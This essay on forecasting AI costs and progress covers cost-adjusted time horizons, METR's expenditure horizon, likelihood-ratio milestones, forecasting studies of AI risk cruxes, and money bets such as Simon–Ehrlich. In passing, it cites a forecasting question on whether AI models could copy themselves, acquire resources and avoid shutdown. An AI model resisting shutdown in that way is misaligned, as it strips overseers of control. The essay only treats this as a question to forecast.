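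Ord's hourly cost already adjusts for task length, and dividing it by a human wage gives the AI's cost as a share of the human cost. He and Redwood therefore measure nearly the same quantity but get different results. Redwood finds that this share has not risen across frontier models. It also finds that horizons still double about every three months when it caps spending at 1/32 of the human cost, or $3.75 an hour at Ord's rate for an engineer.

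The capped result is the best evidence against Ord's claim that hourly costs are rising. A common cap avoids the problem with saturation points, because giving a model an expensive extra option doesn't worsen its result. If recent progress had come mainly from spending a larger share of the human cost, horizons under the cap should have grown much more slowly than the headline trend. A cap may still shorten every horizon. If it cut them all to a quarter of their length, affordable work would trail the best possible work by two doublings, or six months, but that lag wouldn't grow.

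An agent's cost as a share of human cost depends on the same estimates of human time as the horizon. If METR's estimates for long tasks are twice the true figure, agents look half as expensive relative to humans as they are. The tasks are also better specified than most engineering work, in which people spend much of their time finding out what needs doing. In such work, an agent without background knowledge may explore many wrong approaches, so its costs could grow faster than the length of the task.

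Two benchmarks show a steep premium for the best performance. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), which tests agents on AI research and development, Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 0.790, and cost $89.90 a task. GPT-5.5 scored 0.772 for less than a fifth of that, $16.50. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass rate but cost $838 per solved task, compared with $19 for the Chinese model Hunyuan hy4. That comparison somewhat exaggerates the premium, since the tasks a weaker model solves are likely to be easier. Both results support Ord's distinction between what is possible and what is economical. But each benchmark compares models at only one date and leaves out human costs, so neither shows that the gap between the two has widened.

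### METR's expenditure horizon

In July 2026 METR proposed the expenditure horizon, a measure with cost built in. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it makes as much progress on a problem as a person would with the same money. Agents tend to do better than people on smaller budgets and worse on larger ones, so above the horizon it is better to pay a person. Unlike the time horizon, the measure uses a continuous score, and it counts the computation an agent uses for experiments as well as its tokens.

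METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set level of loss as fast as possible. To estimate the cost of human progress, researchers interviewed two leading contributors, who reported about 140 hours of work on six records that together brought a 9.8% improvement. An AI judge's estimates for the other records, scaled up to match the interviews, were consistent with this. METR estimated that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

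It then gave six models up to $10,000 each and started them from a record set in March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The other four models' horizons ranged from $600 to $3,300, with Claude Opus 4.8 highest and GPT-5.5 at $2,300. Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes that made up roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's, and would have rejected others as brittle.

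The dollar figures depend heavily on the assumed cost of human progress:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

On this one problem, newer agents beat people at budgets where older agents achieved nothing, which is hard to reconcile with agents becoming less competitive. But there is also some support for Ord's view, since the newer models kept improving as METR spent thousands of dollars, so their best results were expensive.

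Token prices don't include the computation used to test ideas, which made up 70–90% of the total cost in most runs. If tokens made up the rest, a tenfold fall in token prices would cut the total by only 9–27%. METR attributes some of the computing cost to an inefficient setup that gave agents constant access to 32 chips. It also left out the human contributors' computing costs, which makes the comparison slightly unfair to the agents. Even so, Denain's rate may not apply to research where most of the money is spent on experiments.

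### What each side expects from 2027

Nobody in this dispute denies that bills for individual tasks have risen at the frontier, or that a given capability gets cheaper after it first appears. Much of the apparent conflict arises because Ord uses "expensive" to refer to frontier cost, while Denain uses it to refer to the fixed-performance price.

Redwood and Ord disagree about whether the tasks AI can do affordably will lengthen as fast as the longest tasks it can do at all. If Redwood's trend continued for a year, the horizon at 1/32 of human cost would grow 16-fold. Ord expects practical use to fall further and further behind METR's headline trend. He gives no rate, but in the earlier example, where the first hourly cost doubles each year, the affordable horizon would grow only about sevenfold.

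Ord also expects progress to slow. In February 2026, he wrote in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum that he expected a bit of slowdown that year, though not necessarily much, because developers could still increase RL roughly a hundredfold in total. He expected appreciable slowing from 2027. He added that METR's horizons might keep rising partly because of higher spending, so a continued rise wouldn't prove him wrong. His theory predicts that developers will either pay more for each human-equivalent hour or progress more slowly, so steady growth in horizons at a fixed share of human cost would count against it.

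Evidence from late 2026 is mixed. METR's investigation of Anthropic found faster progress there since October 2025 and, as The Indian Express reports, no sign of significant bottlenecks ahead. This is evidence against even a slight slowdown in 2026, at least at Anthropic. But *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds that the length of tasks AI reliably completes inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Ord predicted such a widening gap, but Naam attributes it to the messiness of real work. If Naam is right, the gap could keep growing even if agents cost almost nothing.

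## Choosing milestones that separate rival forecasts

An event helps decide between two forecasts only if the forecasters gave it different probabilities beforehand. Ord and Naam both expect a wider gap between test results and real work, so seeing one wouldn't decide between them. A milestone is a dated, publicly checkable event to which rival forecasters give different probabilities. To design one, the rivals have to find an event they disagree about and word it so that they will later agree on whether it happened.

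Many published predictions can be scored but don't by themselves test one forecaster against another. *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)* (Ren and Khoja, 2025) gives probabilities for dozens of dated events. For example, it gives a 90% chance that by the end of March 2027, AI agents will complete software tasks that take people at least eight hours, with a success rate of 50% or more. This doesn't test Ren and Khoja against a rival until the rival also gives a probability. If the rival also gives 90%, the outcome won't favour either of them. If the rival gives 45%, the result favours Ren and Khoja by 2 to 1 if agents reach the milestone in time, and the rival by 5.5 to 1 if they don't.

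Those figures are likelihood ratios, and an observer can use them directly:

> likelihood ratio = probability the first forecaster gave to the outcome ÷ probability the second gave to it
>
> new odds on the first forecaster = old odds × likelihood ratio

### How strong a test is, and how long it takes

Suppose one forecaster expects the price of a fixed level of performance to fall 3-fold a year, and another expects it to fall 10-fold. Both expect the log price to deviate from its trend with a standard deviation of 0.9 log points after one year, growing with the square root of time. Errors grow this way in Farmer and Lafond's random walk if the trend is known.

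A fair threshold lies midway between the two forecasts on a log scale. After one year, that is a fall of √(3 × 10), or 5.5-fold, which is 0.60 log points, or two-thirds of a standard deviation, from each forecast. The first forecaster should therefore give the milestone a 25% chance and the second a 75% chance, so the likelihood ratio is 3 whether or not the milestone is met. The same calculation gives the other rows of the table.

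| Years | Threshold | Chance if prices fall 3-fold a year | Chance if prices fall 10-fold a year | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3-fold | 32% | 68% | 2.1 |
| 1 | 5.5-fold | 25% | 75% | 3.0 |
| 2 | 30-fold | 17% | 83% | 4.8 |
| 3 | 164-fold | 12% | 88% | 7.1 |
| 5 | 4,900-fold | 7% | 93% | 14 |

Waiting makes the test stronger because the gap between the forecasts grows in proportion to time, while the error grows only with the square root of time. An observer who starts undecided will be 75% confident in one forecaster after a year and 88% confident after three. The one-year result has a one in four chance of favouring the wrong forecaster, but someone who has to sign a contract or set a budget next year may still prefer it because the three-year result would come too late.

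The table slightly overstates how well long tests separate the forecasts, because it leaves out each forecaster's uncertainty about the yearly rate. If each forecaster estimated the rate from only four yearly price changes and allowed for the error in that estimate, the three-year ratio would drop from 7.1 to 4.2, and even a much longer test would not raise it above about 10.

Moving the threshold away from the midway point makes one outcome more informative and the other less. With a threshold of 10-fold after one year, the slower forecaster gives the milestone a 9% chance and the faster one gives it 50%. Meeting it would favour the faster forecaster by 5.5 to 1, but missing it would favour the slower one by only 1.8 to 1. Averaging over both forecasts, an observer should expect to learn somewhat less from this threshold than from the midway one.

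The rival forecasters should also record the price itself. A yes-or-no milestone counts a 6-fold fall and a 30-fold fall as the same result, although the exact price would favour the faster forecaster by 1.15 to 1 in the first case and 12.5 to 1 in the second. On average, the one-year milestone keeps only about 60% of the evidence in the price. But two people can more easily agree on whether a price passed a line than on a full probability distribution for it.

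### Related milestones

Multiplying the likelihood ratios of several milestones is correct only if their errors are independent. Suppose the price passes both the one-year and three-year thresholds in the table. Multiplying the ratios gives 21, but a lucky first year also helps the price pass the later threshold, and allowing for that overlap lowers the combined ratio to 9. The one-year result therefore adds little to the three-year result, although it arrives two years earlier.

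Milestones for different benchmarks in the same year also provide overlapping evidence, because one cheap model can lower the price on all of them. If five one-year milestones each have a ratio of 3, and the errors in any two prices have a correlation of 0.5, meeting all five gives a combined ratio of about 11. Multiplying the five ratios would give more than 200. If the correlation were 1, meeting all five would provide no more evidence than meeting a single milestone.

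### The Forecasting Research Institute's search for informative questions

A price forecast can be tested against later prices, but people who disagree about an event in 2100 need earlier events that bear on it. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes an attempt by the Forecasting Research Institute to find such events through an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify evidence that would change their minds. In April and May 2023, the Institute brought together 11 people worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 (median probability 25%) and 11 sceptics (median 0.1%). Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts.

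Pairs of opponents summarised each other's views on video calls and proposed "cruxes", events before 2030 that would change their forecasts. The researchers turned the most promising of about 250 ideas into 33 questions that participants spent ten minutes each forecasting and four that took about an hour each. For each question, participants gave the probability of the event and the probability of catastrophe if it happened. The researchers then calculated the probability of catastrophe if it didn't happen, since the two cases, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the participant's overall forecast.

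They scored each question by its value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to improve their forecast of the final outcome:

> value of information = *P*(yes) × *D*(yes) + *P*(no) × *D*(no)
>
> *D* = *p* × ln(*p* ÷ *u*) + (1 − *p*) × ln((1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *u*))

Here *u* is the person's current probability of catastrophe, and *p* is their probability after learning that answer. An event scores low if the person thinks it is almost impossible, even if it would change their mind completely.

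In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, someone gives a catastrophe a 20% chance and a nearer event a 35% chance. They would raise their forecast of catastrophe to 28% if the nearer event happened and lower it to 15.7% if it didn't. *D* is 0.018 in the first case and 0.006 in the second, and the average weighted by the chance of each is 0.010. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would give a value of 0.50, so the question provides about 2% of the maximum. That was typical of the worried group's best questions.

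The price milestones score much higher on the same scale. For an observer undecided between rates of 3-fold and 10-fold, the one-year milestone supplies 19% of the maximum and the three-year milestone supplies 46%. They score higher because they measure the disputed quantity itself and the observer is choosing between only two rates.

Rosenberg and colleagues also calculated how much each question would be expected to narrow the gap between two people's forecasts. The best question they found was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. In the median pair, a sceptic put the probability of catastrophe at 0.2% and a worried participant put it at 22.9%. A yes would widen their gap to about 30 percentage points, and a no would narrow it to about 19. The researchers gave yes a 22% probability,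 a compromise between the pair's own estimates, and calculated that the expected gap would shrink from 22.7 points to 21.5, a reduction of about 5%.

The discussion did little more to resolve the disagreement. By the end, the worried group's median had fallen to 20% and the sceptics' had risen to 0.12%, and several participants attributed their changes to outside events. Opponents could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the remaining gap. The result may partly reflect the choice of final question, since forecasters can infer only so much about the following seventy years from seven years of evidence.

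The question that ranked second for narrowing disagreement was whether, by 2030, the computation needed for the best performance on a leading benchmark would drop a hundredfold within a single month. Participants took such a drop as a sign that AI had learned to improve itself. But the answer would settle only about 1.4% of the median pair's disagreement, and the question's one-sentence wording leaves unclear whether the computation is for training a model or running it, and who decides which benchmark is "most commonly-used". A large drop could also happen without self-improvement if an efficient model came out after a wasteful one, such as GPT-5 after Grok 4.

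In a second project, described in *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to get better questions by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters individually for about an hour each. Each interviewee first gave a probability of human extinction from AI by 2100, then named an event that was at least 10% likely to happen by, say, 2030 and would raise that probability a lot. Assuming that event had happened, they named another for a later date, and so on along one branch of a tree.

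The researchers turned the experts' answers into 75 questions. They drafted several versions of each question and checked whether any could resolve "yes" when the event the expert had in mind hadn't happened, or "no" when it had. They also adjusted thresholds that made one outcome nearly certain. Eight superforecasters then estimated how a "yes" or "no" to each question would change their views. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites.

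That comparison rests on eight people's guesses, many made in under a minute, about how they would react to future events. It doesn't yet show that the answers will change anyone's mind by that much. The best question scored only 6.3% of the maximum, though the best from the forecasting sites scored 0.28%.

Two of the project's techniques would suit cost forecasts. The superforecasters gave probabilities for combinations of answers to four questions, such as yes to the first two and no to the others, which shows how much the questions overlap. Rivals with several price milestones could do the same instead of multiplying ratios. The Institute also posted its four most informative questions publicly as conditional pairs, listed on Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024). In a conditional pair, people forecast the final outcome twice, once assuming the earlier event happens and once assuming it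 doesn't. A cost forecaster could give a price for 2035 under each outcome of a 2028 milestone. If the two prices are the same, the milestone is irrelevant to the 2035 forecast, however much the rivals disagree about whether it will be reached.

### Five draft milestones

The drafts below cover the quantities on which published estimates differ most usefully. Each threshold is midway, on a log scale, between two published rates. The thresholds, probabilities and likelihood ratios are calculated from those rates and an assumed error, and the researchers who published the rates have not endorsed them as forecasts for these dates. The assumed yearly error is 0.9 log points except for hardware, where 0.3 seems more realistic because measured growth has ranged from 6% a year to a doubling.

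The first concerns the price of hardware:

> In Epoch AI's series, the AI chips sold in the fourth quarter of 2028 have at least 2.7 times the performance per dollar of those sold in the fourth quarter of 2025.

Both values must come from the same edition of the series, because Epoch AI may revise old figures. They should be in constant dollars and count operations multiplied by their number of bits, which excludes gains from lower precision. Rental prices don't count. Rahman's rate of 1.30-fold a year implies a rise of 2.2-fold over the three years, and Epoch AI's newer rate of 1.49-fold implies 3.3-fold. These predictions are so close that the milestone has a ratio of only 1.9. At this level of error, a test between the two rates would need about nine years to reach a ratio of 3 and 26 years to reach 7. Chip prices alone will do little to settle a disagreement about a thousandfold fall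 in AI prices.

The price of a completed task separates published rates better:

> The lowest cost per question at a fixed score falls at least 69-fold from the fourth quarter of 2026 to the fourth quarter of 2028, averaged over the benchmarks and scores in Epoch AI's cost data.

For each of the eight quarters, the judge averages the change in log cost over every score that some model had reached by the start of the quarter, then adds the eight averages. This lets new scores enter over time, as they did in the data behind both published rates. Testing on a single new score would favour the faster forecaster, because costs fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score. The judge excludes scores that only the developer has reported and prices offered for less than 90 days. Gundlach and colleagues' rate of 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond implies a 28-fold fall in cost over the eight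 quarters, and Emberson and Roodman's rate of 13-fold a year implies a 169-fold fall.

Zhu's index would be the wrong rival here, because it averages the token prices of all models on sale and not just the cheapest.

A third milestone uses only open-weight models, for which one company's pricing strategy matters less:

> By 31 December 2028, the cost per question of an open-weight model that reaches a chosen score is at least 10.6 times lower than on 31 December 2026.

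The chosen score is one that a quarter of the models on sale reach at the end of 2026. The cost is what the third-cheapest host charges, excluding the model's own developer, so one seller's loss-making offer can't decide the result. Gundlach and colleagues' rate for open-weight models, 4.6-fold a year, implies a 21-fold fall over two years. Zhu's rate for the cheapest model above a similar threshold, 2.3-fold a year, implies a 5.3-fold fall, but it measures token prices across all models. Using it here assumes that the number of tokens per question stays the same and that open-weight prices fall as fast as others.

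At the frontier, the disputed quantity is an increase:

> On a benchmark named in advance, the model with the record score on 31 December 2027 costs at least 7.3 times as much per question as the model that held the record on 31 December 2026.

An independent tester must have run both models at the settings that produced their records, and the judge uses list prices on the day of each record. The benchmark should start with plenty of room for improvement. Gundlach and colleagues found yearly increases from 3-fold to 18-fold on different benchmarks, so the milestone tests which end of their range is the better guide to a new benchmark. The ratio of 5.3 in the table below is probably too high, because a single release can change the cost of the record severalfold. With a yearly error of 1.5 log points, the ratio would be 2.6.

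The last milestone puts a number on Ord's dispute with Redwood:

> With spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the length of the longest task that an agent completes half the time grows at least 10.5-fold from December 2026 to December 2027.

The test uses METR's task set, run with Redwood's cap. The human wage and the estimated human times must be the same at both dates, and the judge excludes tasks that no person has been timed on. Redwood's doubling every three months implies 16-fold growth a year. The slower rate is METR's headline trend of 6.9-fold a year. This is a generous stand-in for Ord's view, since Ord expects affordable tasks to lag behind that trend.

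| Milestone | Date | Slower rate | Faster rate | Chance under slower rate | Chance under faster rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware performance per dollar | End of 2028 | 1.30-fold | 1.49-fold | 35% | 65% | 1.9 |
| Cost per question at a fixed score | End of 2028 | 5.3-fold | 13-fold | 24% | 76% | 3.2 |
| Open-weight cost per question | End of 2028 | 2.3-fold | 4.6-fold | 29% | 71% | 2.4 |
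| Frontier cost per question | End of 2027 | 3-fold | 18-fold | 16% | 84% | 5.3 |
| Task length at 1/32 of human cost | End of 2027 | 6.9-fold | 16-fold | 32% | 68% | 2.1 |

Multiplying the figures in the last column together would be a mistake, because the rows compare different pairs of rates, and a forecaster can accept some of the faster rates without accepting all of them. The second and third milestones also overlap heavily, since the cheapest model at a given score may well be an open-weight one.

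### Clauses that keep a milestone from failing

A milestone can fail even when both forecasters act in good faith, usually because the measure stops working before the milestone's date. Benchmark records quickly approach 100%, at which point a better model can't score much higher and the record-holder may be only the cheapest of several near-perfect models. The measured frontier cost could then fall while the cost of the hardest work rises. The forecasters can name a second, harder benchmark at the start and switch to it once any model scores above, say, 90% on the first. To join the two series, they measure the cost on both benchmarks on the day of the switch and use only later changes in cost on the new one.

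Cancelling the milestone instead often favours one forecaster. Suppose the faster forecaster gives a 50% chance that the benchmark will saturate in time, and the slower one gives 10%. Saturation would then be 5-to-1 evidence for the faster forecaster, and a clause that cancels the milestone would discard it. The parties should cancel only for reasons about equally likely under both forecasts, such as a publisher closing down.

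Contamination, or training on the test questions, is harder to detect. Zhu's results after removing suspect benchmarks suggest that a milestone based on which model is best might still be reliable despite contamination, while one based on how fast prices fell might not. Developers also supplied 26% of the scores in Zhu's data, and 40% of those on the ten benchmarks that connect older models to newer ones. Under the protective clause, a score counts only if it comes from an independent tester, on questions the tester kept private or wrote after the model's release.

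Subsidies are a problem if the forecasters disagree about production costs but the milestone measures prices. A clause that bans subsidised prices would be unenforceable, because sellers' costs are private. Requiring the same price from three independent hosts for 90 days is easier to check and excludes most promotions, but it won't help if investors are subsidising the whole industry. In that case the forecasters should either agree that the milestone is about prices alone or use a measure closer to cost, such as the chip time each answer takes.

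Even when a list price is unsubsidised, people can disagree about how to measure it. Zhu chose in advance one sales channel per provider and a mix of three input tokens to one output token. The mix matters when a milestone uses token prices. A model priced at $1 per million input tokens and $9 per million output tokens costs $3 per million tokens at Zhu's mix, but $5 at an equal mix. The cost-per-question milestones don't require choosing a mix because they count the tokens each model used.

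A seller can also withdraw the cheapest model before anyone checks the price. That model would still count toward a milestone about the lowest price ever offered, even though customers could no longer buy it. The drafts should therefore require that a new customer can buy the model on the final date. They should also require an archived copy of the price page, with its address and the time of capture, as Zhu kept for every price. The judge has to use the same kind of source at both dates. When Zhu switched from archived pages to live ones for a single month, 462 models appeared that were in no other month's data.

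Vague wording causes the most avoidable disputes. Several of Ren and Khoja's predictions depend on phrases such as "broad public consensus" or a film being "pretty good", and one is for "early 2028" without naming a day. Some others are much more precise. For their prediction that AI will write a first-rate number theory paper by the end of 2029, they name the mathematician who will judge it and limit the AI to $100,000 of computation per paper. Without that limit, an AI that needed $50 million for one paper would count the same as one that needed $50.

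Vague terms weaken a test even if everyone later accepts the judge's decision. In the Institute's collaboration, one participant called a forecast "essentially meaningless" because the answer depended so much on who was judging. Rosenberg and colleagues add that two people may imagine different events from the same words. Someone who expects dangerous AI may take "resists being shut down" to mean defying a government, while a sceptic imagines a technicality. Their probabilities would then refer to different events, so dividing one by the other would not produce a likelihood ratio.

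A question that relies on a named person to judge the outcome should also name a substitute. One question in McCaslin and colleagues' set depends on what the researcher Joe Carlsmith says he believes in 2030, and it passes to a panel of experts if he is unavailable. The price milestones need a similar backup for their data, because Epoch AI or METR may stop updating a series or change its method. The parties should save the current data and method on the day they agree, and choose someone to repeat the calculation if the publisher doesn't.

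## Turning a milestone into a bet

Once two forecasters agree on the wording of a milestone, they can bet money on it. People may exaggerate a probability to sound bold or cautious when they have no money at stake, and a bet gives them a financial reason not to. Suppose someone privately gives a milestone a 40% chance but claims 75% in public. If a rival offers an even bet of $1,000 that the milestone will fail, and they accept, they would lose $200 on average by their private estimate.

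The bettors also have to agree on a measure. The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *Truth Serum* that a bet's force as evidence comes from this agreement, because a loser who accepted the measure beforehand can't credibly reject it afterwards. Refusing a bet is much weaker evidence because, as Caplan points out, anyone can offer terms so lopsided that no sensible opponent would take them.

A bet only partly reveals what people believe. Someone who accepts an even bet should give their side more than a 50% chance, but that could mean 51% or 99%. They may also be betting for publicity, or to insure themselves against an outcome that would hurt them.

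### Odds, stakes and interest

Suppose an optimist gives a milestone a 75% chance and a sceptic gives it 25%. They create a claim that pays the optimist $1 if the milestone is met and the sceptic $1 if it isn't. The optimist contributes the price *p*, and the sceptic contributes 1 − *p*.

> optimist's expected profit = 0.75 − *p*
>
> sceptic's expected profit = 0.75 − (1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

At any price between 25 and 75 cents, both expect to gain. Their expected profits always add up to 50 cents, and the price determines each side's share. At the midpoint, each stakes 50 cents and expects to make 25.

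The midpoint also gives equal expected profits for other pairs of probabilities, but the stakes then differ. If the optimist says 25% and the sceptic says 4%, the midpoint is 14.5 cents and each expects to make 10.5 cents. The optimist risks 14.5 cents for an expected return of 72%, while the sceptic risks 85.5 cents for 12%, and could reasonably ask for a higher price. Splitting the difference also gives both a reason to misstate their views. If the first optimist claimed 60% instead of 75%, the midpoint would drop from 50 cents to 42.5. Forecasters can reduce this problem by publishing their probabilities before anyone proposes a bet.

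The Kelly rule, a standard formula for the size of a bet, maximises the expected logarithm of the bettor's wealth:

> share of wealth to stake = (own probability − price) ÷ (1 − price)

Under the Kelly rule, someone who is 75% confident would stake half their wealth at a price of 50 cents. That is reckless unless the 75% is right. If the true chance is 60%, the best stake is 20% of wealth, and someone who repeatedly staked half would lose about 3% per bet in the long run. The rival's disagreement is also evidence. An optimist who thinks the sceptic is equally well informed might average the two forecasts, get 50%, and have no reason to bet. A sensible stake is therefore far below the Kelly figure, but large enough that losing it would hurt.

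Interest matters if the bettors hand over their stakes at the start. When only the loser pays, at the end, interest makes winning and losing less important in equal measure and doesn't change which odds are acceptable. But if both stakes sit in an account that pays nothing, each bettor needs:

> own probability ÷ own share of the pot > (1 + interest rate)^years

Money invested at 5% a year grows 16% in three years, so the range of prices both sides would accept narrows from 25–75 cents to about 35–65. At a price of 50 cents, the bet is worth making only if it settles within about eight years. For forecasters who give 35% and 65%, as in the hardware milestone above, the limit is about five years. Investing the stakes until the bet settles avoids most of this loss.

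### Paying first and repaying later

Someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe gains little from winning money afterwards. Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects AI to cause human extinction, dealt with this by having Caplan pay at the start. Yudkowsky owes him a larger sum if the world hasn't ended by 2030.

*I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) describes a similar bet. Vasco Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe Grilo €20,000, adjusted for American inflation, in January 2028. Grilo assumed that he could otherwise earn 5% a year after inflation, which would turn €10,000 into about €12,000 over the 3.67 years until repayment. To come out ahead, he therefore needed to expect more than 60% of the repayment, and he expected 90%, or €18,000.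 He estimated his gain at €8,000, but subtracting the €2,000 that the money could have earned elsewhere lowers it to €6,000.

Zach Stein-Perlman, a reader, objected that Colbourn would have done better with an ordinary loan. Extinction would cancel a bank loan too, so the better choice is whichever costs less to repay if the world survives, however likely Colbourn thinks extinction is. Repaying double after 3.67 years is equivalent to paying 21% interest a year plus inflation. At 10% a year he would owe about €14,200. Colbourn replied that he had no steady income and couldn't get a bank loan, while loans secured on cryptocurrency cost about 10% and could rise above 15%. Even at 15% he would owe only €16,700. He said his main motive was to show that he took the danger seriously, so the terms are a poor guide to the exact probability he gives extinction.

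A cost milestone works differently, because a borrower has to repay an ordinary loan whether the milestone succeeds or fails. Suppose the sceptic pays the optimist $1 now and the optimist repays a larger sum only if the milestone fails:

> smallest acceptable repayment = (1 + interest rate)^years ÷ (sceptic's chance of failure × chance of being repaid)
>
> largest acceptable repayment = (1 + interest rate)^years ÷ optimist's chance of failure

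Any repayment between about $1.70 and $4.60 suits both sides, given the 25% and 75% forecasts, a three-year bet, 5% annual interest and a 90% chance that the optimist keeps the agreement. An optimist who expects money to matter less after rapid AI progress might agree to repay even more.

The person who pays first also takes the risk of default. One of Grilo's readers offered to bet up to $10,000 if an asset such as a building secured the debt. Colbourn had heard from someone who had consulted a lawyer that a court wouldn't enforce such a contract. Collateral also makes the bet pointless for the borrower if they have to set aside as much money as they receive. Another reader noted that a person who still expected disaster in late 2027 might spend the money on preventing it instead of repaying. Grilo expected the world to look much as it did in 2024 and Colbourn to pay.

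Bettors can also influence the result. Colbourn's bet funded a campaign to prevent the catastrophe he predicted, but this didn't harm Grilo, who gets repaid only if people survive. A price bet is easier to abuse. A company that hosts an open-weight model could sell 100 billion tokens at 5 cents per million below cost and lose $5,000, less than it might win on a $10,000 bet. Requiring several independent hosts to offer the same price makes this harder. Employees of AI companies may also know about price cuts in advance, so bettors should disclose where they work.

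### The Simon–Ehrlich bet of 1980

The best-known bet on a price trend was between the economist Julian Simon and the biologist Paul Ehrlich. Ehrlich expected population growth to exhaust natural resources and drive up their prices. Simon expected people to respond to scarcity by finding new supplies and substitutes. He let Ehrlich choose the materials and any period longer than a year.

Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and a ten-year period. They put $200 on each metal, $1,000 in total. Simon had first offered $10,000 but reduced it, saying that the principle mattered more than the amount. The loser would pay the change in the basket's price after inflation. If its value had risen to $1,300, Simon would have owed $300. Ehrlich could lose at most $1,000 in 1980 money, since prices can't fall below zero, but Simon's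 possible loss had no limit. The contract also cancelled the bet if the United States was at war in late September 1990.

All five metals got cheaper after inflation. Tin and tungsten prices fell by more than 60%, copper by about 20%, and nickel and chromium only slightly, according to Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025). Weeks (2014) recounts in *The Bet* that Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07 in October 1990, with a sheet of metal prices and no note.

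Accounts differ on how much the basket's price fell. Our World in Data reports a drop of $576 from $1,000, whereas HumanProgress, a website that shares Simon's optimism about resources, gives a real fall of 36%. The $576 cheque was probably in 1990 dollars. American consumer prices rose about 58% over the decade, so it was worth about $365 in 1980 money, or 36% of the basket. The individual metals fell by roughly a third on average, which also fits the lower figure.

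*Luck or skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) tested the same basket over all 99 ten-year periods from 1900 to 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of them, with an average return of 12.8%. He would also have won 59.5% of the 25-year periods. The 1980s were among his 15 worst decades. *Better lucky than good* (Emmett and Grabowski, 2022) treated Simon's side as a short sale, an investment that profits when prices fall. It found that Ehrlich should have won more often than not if he had chosen his basket carefully with the information available in 1980.

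In their article for HumanProgress, Simon's defenders Gale Pooley and Marian Tupy used a different measure, dividing metal prices by the hourly pay of blue-collar workers. Measured in hours of work, the basket got cheaper in 54.2% of ten-year periods from 1900 to 2019, or 69.9% when they left out wartime years. Pay grew faster than consumer prices over the century, so both studies can be right about what they measured. Simon and Ehrlich's bet used metal prices adjusted for consumer inflation.

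None of these percentages shows that either man was likely to win. The 99 periods overlap heavily and cover only about ten separate decades, and ten tosses of a fair coin give six or more heads 38% of the time. When Our World in Data scored each metal separately by decade, the two men won about equally often. Hannah Ritchie, who wrote that analysis, still sides with Simon because prices changed little over more than a century while copper production rose 40-fold and nickel 250-fold. She considers the bet a poor test because both men had theories about the long run, and ten years of prices mostly reflected short-term disturbances.

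One outcome from such a noisy series is only weak evidence. Suppose Ehrlich's theory implied an 80% chance that the basket would rise in any given decade, and Simon's implied 45%. Simon's win would then favour his theory by 55% to 20%, or 2.75 to 1, which would raise an undecided observer's confidence in it from 50% to only 73%. The starting date had a large effect too. Tin was at a historic high in 1980, which helped Simon, just as the high chip rents of late 2026 would help anyone who now bet on cheaper computing.

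AI prices have a much stronger trend than metal prices, so a bet on them would depend less on luck. The bettors can reduce the role of luck further by averaging prices over a quarter and dividing the stake among several periods that don't overlap. They can also make the payment grow with the distance from the dividing line, as it did in Simon's bet. For the forecasters who expect prices to fall 3-fold and 10-fold a year, that line is 5.5-fold. If the loser pays $1,000 for each unit of natural log between the actual fall and the line, the forecaster who expects 10-fold wins about $90 from a 6-fold fall and about $1,700 from a 30-fold fall. Both should agree on a maximum payment, because Simon's possible losses had no limit.

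A longer bet would filter out more of the noise, but Econlib notes that one of the bettors might not live to pay or collect. Simon and Ehrlich never agreed on a second bet. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered to bet that 15 trends, such as temperature and the area of tropical forest, would get worse over a decade. Simon refused, comparing the offer to a bet on the condition of a running track when his prediction was about the athletes. Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak found in *Care to Wager Again?* that the trends they could measure favoured Ehrlich and Schneider in the first decade. But many of those trends could worsen without contradicting Simon's prediction that people's lives would improve.

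### The 2022 bet on short AI timelines

In 2022 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu responded to a post that gave more than a 30% chance of extremely dangerous AI within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, offered up to $1,000 against this view. AGI means artificial general intelligence, which is roughly AI that can do most of what people can. They bet that no more than one of these seven events would happen by a set date:

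- AI scores above 80% on every subject in MMLU.
- AI scores above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator.
- AI solves more than 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt.
- AI wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
- A robot reliably loads and unloads a dishwasher at close to human speed.
- Tesla's self-driving system makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.
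- A developer trains a single model with more than 10³⁰ FLOP, or with computation that would cost $1 billion from cloud providers.

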